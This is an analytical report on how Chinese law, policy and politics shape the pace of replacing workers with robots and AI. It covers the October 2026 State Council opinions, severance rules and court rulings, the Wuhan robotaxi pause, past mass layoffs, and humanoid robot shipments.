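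They also tend to live where other work is available. Shenzhen and Dongguan, the two cities where exposure to robots rose most between 2000 and 2016, also had the largest increases in employment relative to their registered population. Officials would probably face more pressure in a town that depends on one shrinking industry, particularly if its factories are losing customers to more automated rivals elsewhere.

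Workers can resent robots even if they keep their jobs. *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) found evidence that robots reduced physical strain in Chinese factories, but that fear of being replaced may have harmed workers' mental health. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* reports fewer workplace injuries in cities with more robots, mainly because existing jobs became safer. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) instead found that manufacturing workers' physical and mental health both got worse. If robots do make work safer, some workers may welcome them as long as their own jobs aren't at risk.

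So far, industrial robots have given officials little reason to slow robotization. Many less-educated people have probably lost their jobs to robots, but the losses have been scattered and easy to attribute to something else. That could change as the number of robots grows. Most of the studies end before 2020, and Chinese factories installed more than three and a half times as many robots in 2025 as in 2016.

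General-purpose robots could affect jobs differently. A fixed arm that welds car doors leaves many other tasks for people, and the productivity effect creates jobs only because somebody has to do those tasks. If a humanoid can also load the welding machine, check the doors and sweep the floor, a factory could double its output without hiring anyone. Shen could no longer move five workers to a new production line if robots were already running it.

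Automation could also start to affect different workers. Fixed robot arms seem to have hurt men more than women, but according to an International Labour Organization report cited by Chan and Fu, women are at greater risk from AI, partly because many of them assemble electronics. Robots with nimble enough hands could take over that work.

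## What the employment rules require of firms and officials

China's central government now tells officials to be careful about using AI in industries that employ many people, but it has not stopped factories from buying robots that would eliminate jobs. The penalties that could hurt a factory come from an older law on dismissal. An employer who dismisses someone because a machine has taken over the job may have to pay double severance, which can add almost two years to the time the machine takes to pay for itself. If the worker resigns before being dismissed, the employer usually pays nothing.

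### From a passage in AI Plus to a separate document

AI Plus, which the State Council released in August 2025, covered jobs in a short passage. Two months later Hunan province included employment-risk assessments in its own version, aimed at "reducing the impact on employment", according to Geopolitechs. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a separate document, and in October the General Office of the State Council, the cabinet's secretariat, issued one. The General Office can instruct every province and ministry, including MIIT and the NDRC.

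The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, released in June, treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement. Officials are to assess how major policies and projects affect jobs, and to be careful about policies that would clearly reduce employment. When considering an investment project, they are to treat the number of jobs it provides as an "important reference". The plan sets no minimum number of jobs, so a highly automated plant can still go ahead.

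The plan also calls for a system to monitor employment and give early warning of job losses from AI. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* cites a Bloomberg report that officials intend to track industrial electricity use, social insurance records and mobile payments, but the plan mentions none of these. A warning would slow robotization only if officials responded by limiting the use of machines, but the responses in the plan are mostly financial, such as unemployment insurance and reserve funds in places that can afford them.

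The Next Web points out that the plan, unlike its predecessor, has no target for new urban jobs. CCPIT's *China rolls out labor plan to cap urban jobless rate at 5.5%* (2026) reports that the labour ministry did set a ceiling in July, aiming to keep urban unemployment within 5.5 percent until 2030. October's rate was not far below that, but the official rate leaves out migrants who have gone back to their villages, so robots could replace many workers without pushing the rate over the ceiling.

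### The opinions of October 2026

The General Office's opinions, document No. 29 of 2026, are dated 16 October and came out a week later. In China, "opinions" are policy documents that a higher office uses to instruct lower ones. The General Office addressed these to provincial governments and central ministries, so they create no direct legal duties for companies. Most of the 18 clauses are about creating jobs, training people and supporting those who lose their jobs. Clauses 6 and 7 are the most likely to slow automation.

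In clause 6, the General Office tells officials to promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. It tells them to be cautious about how widely, intensively and quickly AI is used in labour-intensive industries, and to keep the impact on workers as small as possible. This is probably the closest the central government has come to telling officials to slow automation.

The General Office does not define a labour-intensive industry, set a maximum pace or explain how to check that officials are being cautious. Officials in one garment town could cite clause 6 to refuse subsidies for sewing robots, while officials in the next town could grant them under the same clause, arguing that local factories cannot find enough young people to sew.

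The General Office also encourages companies to "explore" a buffer period before people lose their jobs. A company introducing AI on a large scale would warn the affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The opinions do not specify how long the period should last, and companies can ignore the suggestion without breaking any rule. iFlytek's founder, Liu Qingfeng, had proposed a period of 6 to 12 months.

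Clause 7 is firmer. It requires officials reviewing an AI project in a "market-access field" to assess the risk to employment at the same time if the project might cause large job losses. Market-access fields are, roughly, those in which a company needs official permission to operate. In other fields, officials are to assess this risk for AI projects as local conditions allow, which lets them decide whether to do so.

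Suppose a company applies to run 500 driverless delivery vans in a city that requires a permit. Officials reviewing the application would have to estimate how many couriers might lose work. If they expected 800 couriers to lose work, the relevant departments would have to arrange help for them. But clause 7 does not require officials to reject the application or allow fewer vans, so the assessment might lead to nothing more than a training course for couriers. An appliance maker that adds robot arms to its existing plant would probably not need this kind of permission.

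In clause 18, the General Office adds job losses from AI to the risks covered by existing arrangements for preventing large-scale unemployment. Officials must prepare response plans and deal jointly with labour disputes linked to AI. The clause doesn't mention temporarily halting some uses of AI, though officials could include that in their plans. The table sorts the main measures by how much they require.

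| Clause | Measure | Who should act | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Use AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers | Officials | Duty, but hard to check |
| 6 | Be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials | Duty, but hard to check |
| 6 | Create a buffer period before job losses | Companies | Encouragement |
| 7 | Assess job risks of AI projects in market-access fields | Officials reviewing the project | Duty if large losses are possible |
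| 7 | Assess job risks of other AI projects | Officials | Discretion |
| 12 | Help displaced workers and pay unemployment benefits on time | Officials | Duty toward eligible workers |
| 17 | Survey AI's effects on jobs and set up research centres | Officials and researchers | Study |
| 18 | Prepare for large job losses caused by AI | Officials | Duty |

### Who would enforce them

The General Office makes labour departments and development and reform commissions at each level of government responsible for coordinating the work. The commissions (the NDRC and its local counterparts) also promote robots. The opinions include no deadlines, numerical limits or penalties for officials or companies.

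Chinese officials who ignore instructions from above can still damage their careers, because their superiors decide on promotions. But a mayor who automates quickly without trouble can claim to have been careful enough, a claim that is harder to make after mass layoffs and protests. Clause 6 will therefore probably matter most to officials who already expect unrest.

The General Office also tells officials to spread AI by continuing AI Plus, using government investment funds to support AI companies, and making AI cheaper and easier for small firms to adopt. Many small firms are in labour-intensive industries, where officials are supposed to be cautious. An official can try to satisfy both instructions by promoting tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but the factory owner decides how to use the tools.

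In 北京日报's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, explains the thinking behind the opinions. He argues that workers can learn new skills or move to other industries if technology changes gradually, so the main danger is a large, sudden shock. He thinks the state can use policy to influence the pace of AI but should not hinder innovation. On this view, officials would slow automation only when people were losing jobs faster than they could find new ones.

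Wei Qijia of the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC, would go further. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that he suggested regulating unnecessary displacement of workers that brings society no corresponding benefit. An example might be a self-service till that merely makes customers do the cashier's work. Such a rule could stop some automation, but officials would have to decide which machines were useful enough, and the General Office has not asked them to do that.

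### Robots or only "AI applications"?

The General Office refers throughout to "AI applications" and never mentions robots. The term presumably covers a humanoid that uses an AI model to recognize and pick up parts, but probably not a welding arm that repeats a fixed series of movements, although the arm may replace more people. Officials who followed the wording closely could therefore assess the job risks of a chatbot and ignore those of a line of 200 conventional robots.

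This gap may shrink as more industrial robots use AI. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If factories follow January's official advice to build AI agents into their machines, the opinions will cover more of their robots. For now, a company that wants to avoid an assessment has some reason to describe its new equipment as ordinary automation.

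### When an employer may dismiss someone

The Labor Contract Law, in force since 2008, applies to dismissals regardless of which machine or software has taken over the work. Its text, in China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012), limits the grounds for ending someone's contract and sets what the employer must pay for doing so. It does not require an employer to get permission before buying a machine.

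The simplest way for an employer to end a contract is by agreement. If the employer proposes this and the worker accepts, the worker is entitled to severance of one month's pay for each year of service. The law caps the payment for people who earn more than three times the local average wage, but this affects few factory workers. Many disputes begin when the worker refuses the offer.

Under Article 40, an employer may dismiss a worker without the worker's agreement if a "major change in objective circumstances" since they signed the contract has made it impossible to carry out. The two sides must first have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, and must pay severance in either case.

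Article 41 covers layoffs of at least 20 people, or at least 10 percent of the workforce if that is fewer than 20. "Major technological innovation" is one of the permitted grounds, but an employer using it must first try changing contracts. The employer must also explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days in advance, listen to their opinions and report its plan to the labour department, though it does not need the department's approval.

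Employers cannot use either article to dismiss pregnant women, some workers with injuries or illnesses, or anyone who has worked for the company for at least 15 years in a row and is less than five years from retirement. In a mass layoff, they must prioritize keeping workers with long or open-ended contracts and those who are their family's only earner.

These thresholds may make it easier to dismiss many people at once than a few. Suppose a factory with 250 workers buys a machine that replaces two of them. It cannot use Article 41, because two people are too few. If the courts do not accept the machine as a major change under Article 40, the factory needs the workers' consent. If it instead buys equipment that replaces 25 people, it can try to use Article 41.

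However, companies have rarely used Article 41 for AI-related layoffs. *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), an article in the trade unions' national newspaper 工人日报, quotes the lawyer Yu Yue, who blames unclear standards, strict procedures and high costs. A layoff of 25 people also gives them a common grievance and a month to organize, which many companies and mayors want to avoid.

### The court rulings

The first widely reported ruling concerned Liu, who had collected map data for a technology company in Beijing since 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department. It dismissed him at the end of the year, citing a major change in objective circumstances. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that arbitrators ruled for Liu and that the company lost in two courts. The company had to pay him 791,815 yuan, according to Stephen G.

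The arbitrators relied on guidance from Beijing's high court and labour arbitration commission. According to 北京日报's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025), a major change is one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, and that makes the contract impossible to carry out or so costly that continuing would be clearly unfair. Typical examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. Liu's employer had chosen to adopt AI to compete better, and the arbitrators concluded that it was trying to pass a normal business risk on to him.

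Zhou checked the answers of AI models at a technology company in Hangzhou until AI took over much of that work. His employer offered him a lower post and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him. Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that Zhou won at arbitration and in two courts. The appeal court held that the company was neither shrinking nor in financial difficulty, and that such a large pay cut was unreasonable. Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan.

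In a third case, from Guangzhou, a company abolished the post of a graphic designer named Wei after introducing an AI drawing system. It paid him ordinary severance and a month's pay in place of notice. 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) reports that the arbitrators sided with the company, but two courts ruled for Wei and awarded him about 35,000 yuan more. The company still employed designers for complex projects, had not trained Wei to work with AI and could not prove that it had offered him another post.

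The judge, Chen Shiyuan, did not rule out an employer winning a later case. In 工人日报's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026), she says courts cannot treat every replacement by AI alike. They should ask whether AI has taken over a particular job in a particular industry in a way the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control. They should also ask whether the work has disappeared for good and whether training or a transfer could keep the person employed.

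A factory that brings in a robot would usually struggle to meet that test, because its managers choose the robot, often after months of planning, and can hardly claim they didn't foresee the change. Their best case might be that customers no longer accept parts inspected by hand, so the factory has to automate or close. Even then, they would have to show that they had looked for other work for the inspectors.

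Shen Jianfeng, a law professor whom 工人日报 also interviewed, would rule out Article 40 altogether. He points out that the law lists major technological innovation as a ground for mass layoffs in Article 41, but not as a ground for dismissing individuals. He therefore thinks employers who replace people with AI should have to follow the stricter procedure for mass layoffs. If courts adopted his view, a company that wanted to dismiss two or three people would normally need their agreement.

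### How much weight a model case has

Beijing's labour bureau published Liu's case in December 2025 as one of ten "typical cases" of the year. The Hangzhou court released Zhou's in a similar set on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment*. Chinese courts and ministries use such cases to show how they think others should decide similar disputes. Unlike higher-court precedents in England or the United States, these cases do not bind lower courts.

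A Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. expected Liu's case to serve as a reference in the city and perhaps to influence arbitrators elsewhere, particularly in the north. The arbitrators' decision against Wei shows that officials could decide similar cases differently. But courts in three large cities have now rejected the same argument from employers, so companies would be unwise to rely on it.

None of the three workers had a factory job, and software took over the work in each case. The same reasoning would apply to a robot, because buying one is also a business decision. But a migrant who loses a job loading machines may find that reasoning harder to use, because less money is at stake. Liu and Zhou could expect hundreds of thousands of yuan if they won, while a worker with two years' service and a monthly wage of 7,000 yuan could expect at most 28,000.

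Many employees never start a case. Chinese internet users quoted by Stephen G. complain that arbitration is tedious and that a record of it may put off future employers. They also argue that companies risk little by withholding severance, since at worst they may have to pay what they already owed. The law provides double severance for unlawful dismissal, but only workers who bring a successful claim can collect it.

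The rulings may have more influence outside court than in it. A worker who has read about them can reject ordinary severance and ask for something between that amount and double. An employer who expects to lose will often find it cheaper to settle, which raises the cost of replacing people.

### How severance changes the sums

Suppose a factory owner is considering a machine that costs 300,000 yuan and can replace two workers. Each has worked there for ten years and earns 7,000 yuan a month. The machine would save 14,000 yuan a month in wages and cost 1,000 a month to run, a net saving of 13,000. If the owner owed no severance, the machine would pay for itself in about 23 months.

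Each worker is entitled to ten months' pay in severance, or 70,000 yuan, which makes 140,000 for both. The owner now has to recover 440,000 yuan before making a profit, which takes about 34 months. If he dismisses the workers unlawfully and both win double severance, he has to recover 580,000 yuan, which takes about 45 months.

| How the workers leave | Payment to workers (yuan) | Machine plus payment (yuan) | Payback time |
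|---|---|---|---|
| They resign | 0 | 300,000 | 23 months |
| Lawful severance | 140,000 | 440,000 | 34 months |
| Double pay for unlawful dismissal | 280,000 | 580,000 | 45 months |

An owner who wants his money back within two years, the standard Guotai Securities applied to humanoids, would buy this machine if the two workers had already resigned, but not if he had to pay them severance. The law can therefore delay some purchases, even though it does not mention machines.

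The delay depends mainly on how long people have worked at the factory. In this example, each year of service adds about one month to the payback time. If the two workers had been there for only two years, lawful severance would cost 28,000 yuan and the machine would pay for itself in 25 months, about two months later than with no severance. Severance therefore protects settled workers in older plants much better than young migrants who often change jobs.

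An owner may also gamble on the workers not suing. Suppose he pays ordinary severance but has no lawful ground for dismissal, and each worker has a one-in-four chance of claiming the other half of what he owes and winning. His expected payment is 175,000 yuan, and the payback time is about 37 months, only three months longer than if he had followed the law. He also avoids having to find the workers another job.

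Subsidies can cancel much of the effect. A 30 percent subsidy, the highest MERICS found local governments paying, would save the owner 90,000 yuan and cut his payback time, including lawful severance, from 34 months to 27. One part of the local government would then be helping him replace workers whom another part was supposed to protect.

A compulsory buffer period would also be costly. If the owner had to keep both workers for six months after installing the machine, he would lose 78,000 yuan in savings, more than half the cost of lawful severance. The payback would be delayed by six months even if the workers had not been there long. The General Office could slow some replacements by making the voluntary buffer in clause 6 compulsory and fixing its length.

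### When the cost disappears

A worker can resign with 30 days' written notice and normally receives no severance. Workers who retire and start drawing a pension normally receive none either. Turnover is high in many Chinese factories, so an owner who wants fewer workers may only have to wait a few months for enough people to leave.

People with ten years' service seldom quit, but the owner can avoid paying them severance by moving them to other jobs. Suppose 100 people do similar jobs in his factory and five resign each month. He installs the machine, moves the two experienced workers it replaces into vacated jobs and hires two fewer people. The factory then has two fewer jobs, and the machine recovers its cost in 23 months. The workers must agree to the change in their contracts, but most would probably accept similar work at the same pay.

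An employer that lets a fixed-term contract expire still owes severance, unless it offered to renew on the same or better terms and the worker refused. After ten years' service or two consecutive fixed-term contracts, most workers can insist on a contract with no end date. Short contracts help the employer mainly by limiting workers' length of service, and therefore their severance.

Some factories use labour dispatch, in which an agency employs the workers and hires them out. The law restricts it to temporary, auxiliary and substitute posts and requires the agency to give workers contracts of at least two years. Stephen G. nevertheless lists dispatch among the common ways to avoid employment protection. Local governments are responsible for enforcing labour law, but Stephen G. doubts that they do so consistently, because they also want to attract business.

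Severance is most likely to slow robotization when jobs are scarce, because few workers then resign. But scarce jobs also make workers cheaper to hire and more willing to accept a poor offer. A factory short of orders can also ask them to leave for reasons unrelated to robots.

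## When the Party has protected jobs and when it has cut them

Chinese officials have held back automation to calm workers at least once, after taxi drivers in Wuhan complained about driverless cars in 2024. The reported freeze lasted several months, and robotaxi fleets have since grown several times over. In the late 1990s, by contrast, the leadership decided that state-owned companies employed too many people. Although the Party feared unrest then too, about 28 million workers lost their jobs in six years.

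### The Wuhan robotaxis

Baidu, best known for its search engine, began running Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan in 2022. By mid-2024 it said it had more than 500 there and planned to have 1,000 by the end of the year. A ten-kilometre robotaxi ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 for an ordinary ride-hailing car, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*.

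A local taxi company complained to the authorities in a letter dated 20 June, according to TechNode's *Baidu shares surge on growth prospects of robotaxi business* (2024). Four of the company's 159 taxis had stopped running since April because of falling income. A CNBC report carried by NBC New York says the company asked for lower taxes and for limits on both robotaxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers, though CNBC could not verify the document. Taxi drivers also petitioned the city's transport authority to restrict Apollo Go, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. In July a minor collision involving a robotaxi turned the local dispute into a national one.

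Few jobs were at stake. City officials counted 400 robotaxis and said that each completed up to 20 rides a day, while ride-hailing drivers averaged 13.2. On those figures, the robotaxis did the work of about 600 drivers at most, and some of their passengers might have taken a bus if the rides had not been so cheap. Wuhan had many ride-hailing drivers, in addition to the 24,000 taxi drivers in an estimate cited by Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024).

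Officials at first played down the problem. The transport bureau called the taxi trade "relatively stable". Baidu had already reported people to the police for spreading false information about Apollo Go, and said in May that the police had arrested more than ten suspects.

Scanlon writes that later, for several months in the second half of 2024, the authorities stopped approving new Baidu vehicles and the company's expansion into more cities. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says regulators froze approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025. Neither account cites an official order or gives exact dates. The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration* adds that Wuhan's government reduced its support for Apollo Go, which slowed the service's spread across the city.

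The three accounts are similar enough that officials probably intervened because of the drivers. But Baidu also had commercial reasons to expand slowly. *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* (Wu and Wang, 2024) cites a brokerage's estimate that Apollo Go was losing almost $11,000 a year per car in Wuhan.

There is no report that officials took existing robotaxis off the road because of the drivers' complaints, and officials continued to prepare for more. On 30 December 2024, when the freeze was probably still in force, Wuhan announced that the provincial legislature had approved new rules to support driverless vehicles. Beijing passed its own rules the next day, according to Caixin's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025).

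### Robotaxis after the freeze

Pony.ai, one of Baidu's main rivals, had about 300 robotaxis in August 2024 and about 1,160 at the end of 2025. By 30 September 2026 it had 2,768 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October, 虎嗅网 reports.

Some cities tried to reduce conflict with the taxi trade. When Shanghai licensed eight companies in 2025, it required them to work with traditional taxi companies, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). The stated reason was to draw on the taxi companies' experience. Such partnerships also give taxi company owners a share in the new business and less reason to complain, but they do not guarantee taxi drivers a job.

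The later halts were for safety reasons. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by the bike-sharing company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, and the authorities suspended Hello's service there. On 31 March 2026 about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, trapping some passengers on main roads. Three ministries ordered nationwide safety checks on 14 April, according to Bamboo Works, and regulators stopped issuing new permits.

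| Halt | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Drivers' fears for their jobs | New permits, at least for Baidu | Several months |
| December 2025, Zhuzhou | Two injured pedestrians | Hello's service in the city | Not reported |
| April 2026, nationwide | Mass breakdown in Wuhan | New permits | About three months |
| April 2026, Wuhan | Mass breakdown in Wuhan | All of Apollo Go's commercial rides there | About four months |

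China gradually resumed issuing robotaxi permits after the safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that Apollo Go was taking passengers again in parts of Wuhan by 3 August. Bloomberg wrote in April that Beijing was also weighing public anger about jobs lost to AI, so officials may have had other reasons to welcome the pause. But the halt began with a breakdown and ended after a safety review, and none of these reports mentions conditions to protect drivers' jobs.

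Fleets kept growing even during the nationwide halt. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in May that Pony.ai and its rival WeRide had added hundreds of cars that year and were keeping their targets. Bloomberg's sources had said companies could not add robotaxis without new licences, so some of these cars probably had permits from before the halt. That month Shenzhen also loosened its rules on driverless vehicles, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). In October Guangzhou allowed the carmaker XPeng to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

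Robotaxis are still too few to threaten most drivers. At the Wuhan rates, 10,000 of them would do the work of about 15,000 people, or 0.2 percent of China's more than 7 million ride-hailing drivers. Beijing has therefore not yet had to choose between robotaxis and drivers' jobs on a national scale.

### Couriers and factory workers

Scanlon's report about Meituan's delivery vehicles would be a second case of restraint, but it rests on one unnamed industry representative. It leaves out how many vehicles Meituan had planned and which officials intervened. Meituan could also have held back because the vehicles were expensive or could not carry a meal upstairs. If the report is true, officials can slow automation by speaking privately to one company, and outsiders may never learn of it.

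There seems to be no well-known example of Chinese officials stopping or delaying factory robots to save jobs. Unreported cases may exist, since a mayor could quietly ask a factory owner to wait. But in the 2010s the governments of Zhejiang and Guangdong, two of the main manufacturing provinces, openly subsidized automation under the slogan "replace people with machines". Their choice of slogan suggests they were not afraid of angering factory workers.

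The closest factory case was a dispute over a takeover rather than robots. In July 2009, workers at Tonghua Iron and Steel, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, feared that a takeover by a private company would lead to mass layoffs. They stopped production and beat a manager from that company to death, and the provincial government cancelled the takeover. Workers can therefore make officials abandon a plan, but at Tonghua thousands of them shared an employer and faced the same sudden threat.

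### The state-enterprise layoffs

Until the 1990s, a job in a Chinese state enterprise was usually for life and came with housing, health care and a pension. Many of these companies were losing money and stayed open with state bank loans they could not repay. In 1997 the leadership decided to keep the largest companies and sell, merge or close many of the smaller ones. According to the State Council's 2004 white paper on employment, state enterprises laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003.

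Most of them were at first officially classed as *xiagang*, or "off post", rather than unemployed. They had no work but still belonged to their company on paper. The company sent them to a re-employment service centre, which for up to three years was supposed to pay them a living allowance, keep up their social insurance and help them find work. The company, the government and social funds such as unemployment insurance were each meant to pay about a third of the cost. A bankrupt company often could not pay its share, so some workers received their allowance late or not at all.

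This arrangement also kept the official figures low. The registered urban unemployment rate stayed at 3.1 percent from 1997 to 2000, but Giles, Park and Cai Fang (2006), in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, found that unemployment reached double figures in all five large cities they surveyed. Women and older workers suffered most. Relatively few people received public help, and most of those who lost their jobs depended on their families. Cai later proposed stronger public support.

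Workers protested, especially in the north-east, where whole cities depended on state factories. In March 2002 thousands marched in Liaoyang over unpaid wages and corruption in a bankrupt metal plant. The authorities paid part of what the workers were owed, and a court later sentenced two of the leaders to seven and four years in prison. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee argues in *Against the Law* (2007) that such protests usually stayed within one factory and were aimed at local officials, not the central government. Beijing could therefore let cities settle them one at a time by paying most workers and imprisoning some organizers.

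The layoffs continued despite these protests. They are the strongest evidence that the Party will not always avoid mass unemployment, although officials may have come to fear it more as a result.

### The coal and steel cuts

The next large cuts came with more money for the affected workers. In February 2016 the labour minister, Yin Weimin, said that closing surplus capacity would affect 1.8 million workers, 1.3 million in coal and 500,000 in steel. The central government's 100 billion yuan fund covered both industries, which made about 56,000 yuan available per worker. (Stephen G.'s figure of 77,000 yuan divides the fund among the coal workers alone.) Local governments had to spend the money on the affected workers and could receive extra if they closed more capacity than planned.

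The government met its closure targets early. Premier Li Keqiang told the legislature in March 2018 that China had removed more than 170 million tonnes of steel capacity and 800 million tonnes of coal capacity in five years. He said the government had made arrangements for over 1.1 million workers. These included early retirement and transfers within the same company, so the figure does not measure how many people found new jobs or what they earned.

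Wuhai reportedly avoided petitions, but other mining cities did not. In March 2016 thousands of miners marched in Shuangyashan, in the far north-east, because the state coal company Longmay owed them wages. The provincial governor had just said that Longmay owed its underground miners nothing. He then admitted his mistake, and the company paid some of the wages, but the national programme of closures went ahead.

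### Why the taxi drivers won a pause

The conditions that are supposed to make the Party protect jobs applied at least as strongly to state workers as to Wuhan's taxi drivers.

| | Wuhan robotaxis | State enterprises | Coal and steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High, on city streets | High, with whole factories closing | High in mining and steel towns |
| Concentration | One city | Many cities, worst in the north-east | Mining and steel regions |
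| Ability to organize | Petitions and social media | Strong within each factory | Strong within each company |
| Compensation | None reported | Allowances, sometimes unpaid | 100 billion yuan from Beijing |
| Leadership's wish to act at once | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Outcome | Pause of several months | About 28 million layoffs | Closures ahead of schedule |

Steelworkers and miners knew one another, often lived in company housing and could gather a large protest within hours. This helped them get money but rarely saved their jobs. Compensation made the cuts easier to carry out, but the state-enterprise layoffs went ahead even where workers did not receive it. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of all these factors, but the leadership's wish for a quick result fits the outcomes best.

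That wish depends largely on how much harm waiting does. Every month that a loss-making factory stayed open in 1998 added to the banks' bad loans. A few months without new robotaxi permits did the government almost no harm, and it could start issuing them again whenever it liked. Tang Yao, an economist at Peking University, told Wu and Wang in 2024 that China did not need to go at full speed because it was already at the forefront. Waiting would look more harmful if an American company were clearly ahead.

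Pausing permits is also an ordinary way to protect drivers from competition, whether from machines or other people. The city of Guiyang, where the new competitors were human drivers, stopped issuing new ride-hailing licences for half a year in 2024. The city of Guyuan suspended online ride-hailing altogether because its taxi market was "already saturated".

Factory workers are in a much weaker position than drivers because their job losses are scattered and hard to see, and factory owners usually don't need a permit to automate that officials could withhold. Freeman's old estimate that each robot replaces 15 workers would imply that the robots installed in 2025 displaced about 5.3 million people, more than state enterprises laid off in an average year. The true number is probably much lower, because some new robots replace old ones and companies have since automated many of the easiest jobs.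 Even a fraction of 5.3 million would be a large loss, yet these job losses have caused nothing like the protests of 2002.

The main exception would be a town with one large employer. If a steel company there replaced 5,000 workers with robots within a few months, those workers could organize as the workers in Tonghua did. Officials would probably respond by spreading the job losses over several years or funding early retirement, so the company would still install the robots, but later.

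Couriers have more in common with taxi drivers. A few platforms also control much of the delivery business, so officials can restrain many vehicles by speaking to a handful of managers. The new rules on assessing job risks give officials another reason to look at permits for delivery vans, but delivery robots are still spreading.

The most likely protection for drivers is a slower introduction of robotaxis in each city. *“堵”还是“促”* (李含伟 and 李梦圆, 2024), a study of the Wuhan case that is sympathetic to drivers, recommends only controlling the pace at which driverless cars arrive and helping people who lose their jobs. The Wire China cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that some four million drivers will retire by 2035, which would let cities add many robotaxis with little conflict.

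### Could China absorb mass layoffs again?

Those who expect the Party to protect jobs can argue that the state-enterprise layoffs happened when the economy was stronger. Growth was about 8 percent a year around 2000 and passed 10 percent soon afterwards, as China joined the World Trade Organization and exports boomed. Private factories and building sites needed workers. The growth target is now 4.5 to 5 percent, and construction is one of the industries cutting jobs. Liu Yi, a driver whom Wu and Wang met in Wuhan, had turned to ride-hailing because building work was becoming scarce.

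Many others did the same, and the number of registered ride-hailing drivers rose from 3.5 million in July 2021 to over 7 million in May 2024. Because so many people already rely on such work, the Party is more likely to limit the automation of driving and delivery jobs than it would have been 25 years ago.

The cost of compensating drivers is a less convincing obstacle. Paying each of 7 million ride-hailing drivers 56,000 yuan, the average from the coal and steel fund, would cost about 390 billion yuan. That is less than 0.3 percent of one year's GDP, and it would be spread over many years. Indebted cities would struggle to pay this, but the central government could borrow. A bigger difficulty is deciding whom to pay. A mine has a list of its employees, but many drivers work part-time or for several platforms, and it would be hard to prove that a particular driver lost his income to a machine.

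China was also far poorer in 1998, and it began the layoffs during the Asian financial crisis, when exports were weak and prices were falling. The leadership went ahead because it thought keeping the old companies running would be worse. Slow growth could lead it to accept mass job losses again if it came to see robots as the solution. But it can adjust the pace of robotization city by city, which was much harder to do with layoffs at companies that were already bankrupt. Short local pauses therefore seem more likely than a national halt to robotization or another wave of layoffs on the scale of the 1990s.

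## Do fewer robot makers mean fewer robots at work?

If most of China's humanoid makers closed next year, the closures would hardly affect its factories. Five companies shipped 86 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and fewer than one humanoid in five went to a factory or warehouse. A funding collapse could matter much more around 2030 if it delayed robots that can do the varied jobs fixed arms cannot. In China's crowded electric vehicle and solar panel industries, output kept growing while many firms failed, which leads some people to expect no such delay with humanoids. But those industries met an existing demand for cars and electricity, and the demand for humanoids is much less clear.

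### What humanoids do now

Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide between January and June 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and data collection, and about 19 percent guided visitors or served customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, both more than before.

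The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, gave the same shares in October, according to 金融界's *中国信息通信研究院人工智能研究所等发布报告，2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量超2.2万台* (2026). The figures match so closely that CAICT probably took them from Counterpoint, so its report does not independently confirm them.

Eighteen percent of 22,000 is about 4,000 robots. Fewer than that do regular production work, because factories buy many humanoids only to test them. CAICT itself warns that rising shipments do not mean the robots run continuously, according to 观潮新消费's *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026). Many robots that companies rent out for shows are switched on fewer than ten days a month.

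Public tenders also suggest that factories are minor customers. *具身智能挤了一年泡沫，还剩什么？* (郑久宇, 2026) cites a count of 218 Chinese tenders for humanoids, worth 1.7 billion yuan, in the first half of 2026. Industrial firms accounted for 21 percent, and most of their orders were for prototype tests, showrooms or training. Schools and research institutes accounted for over half.

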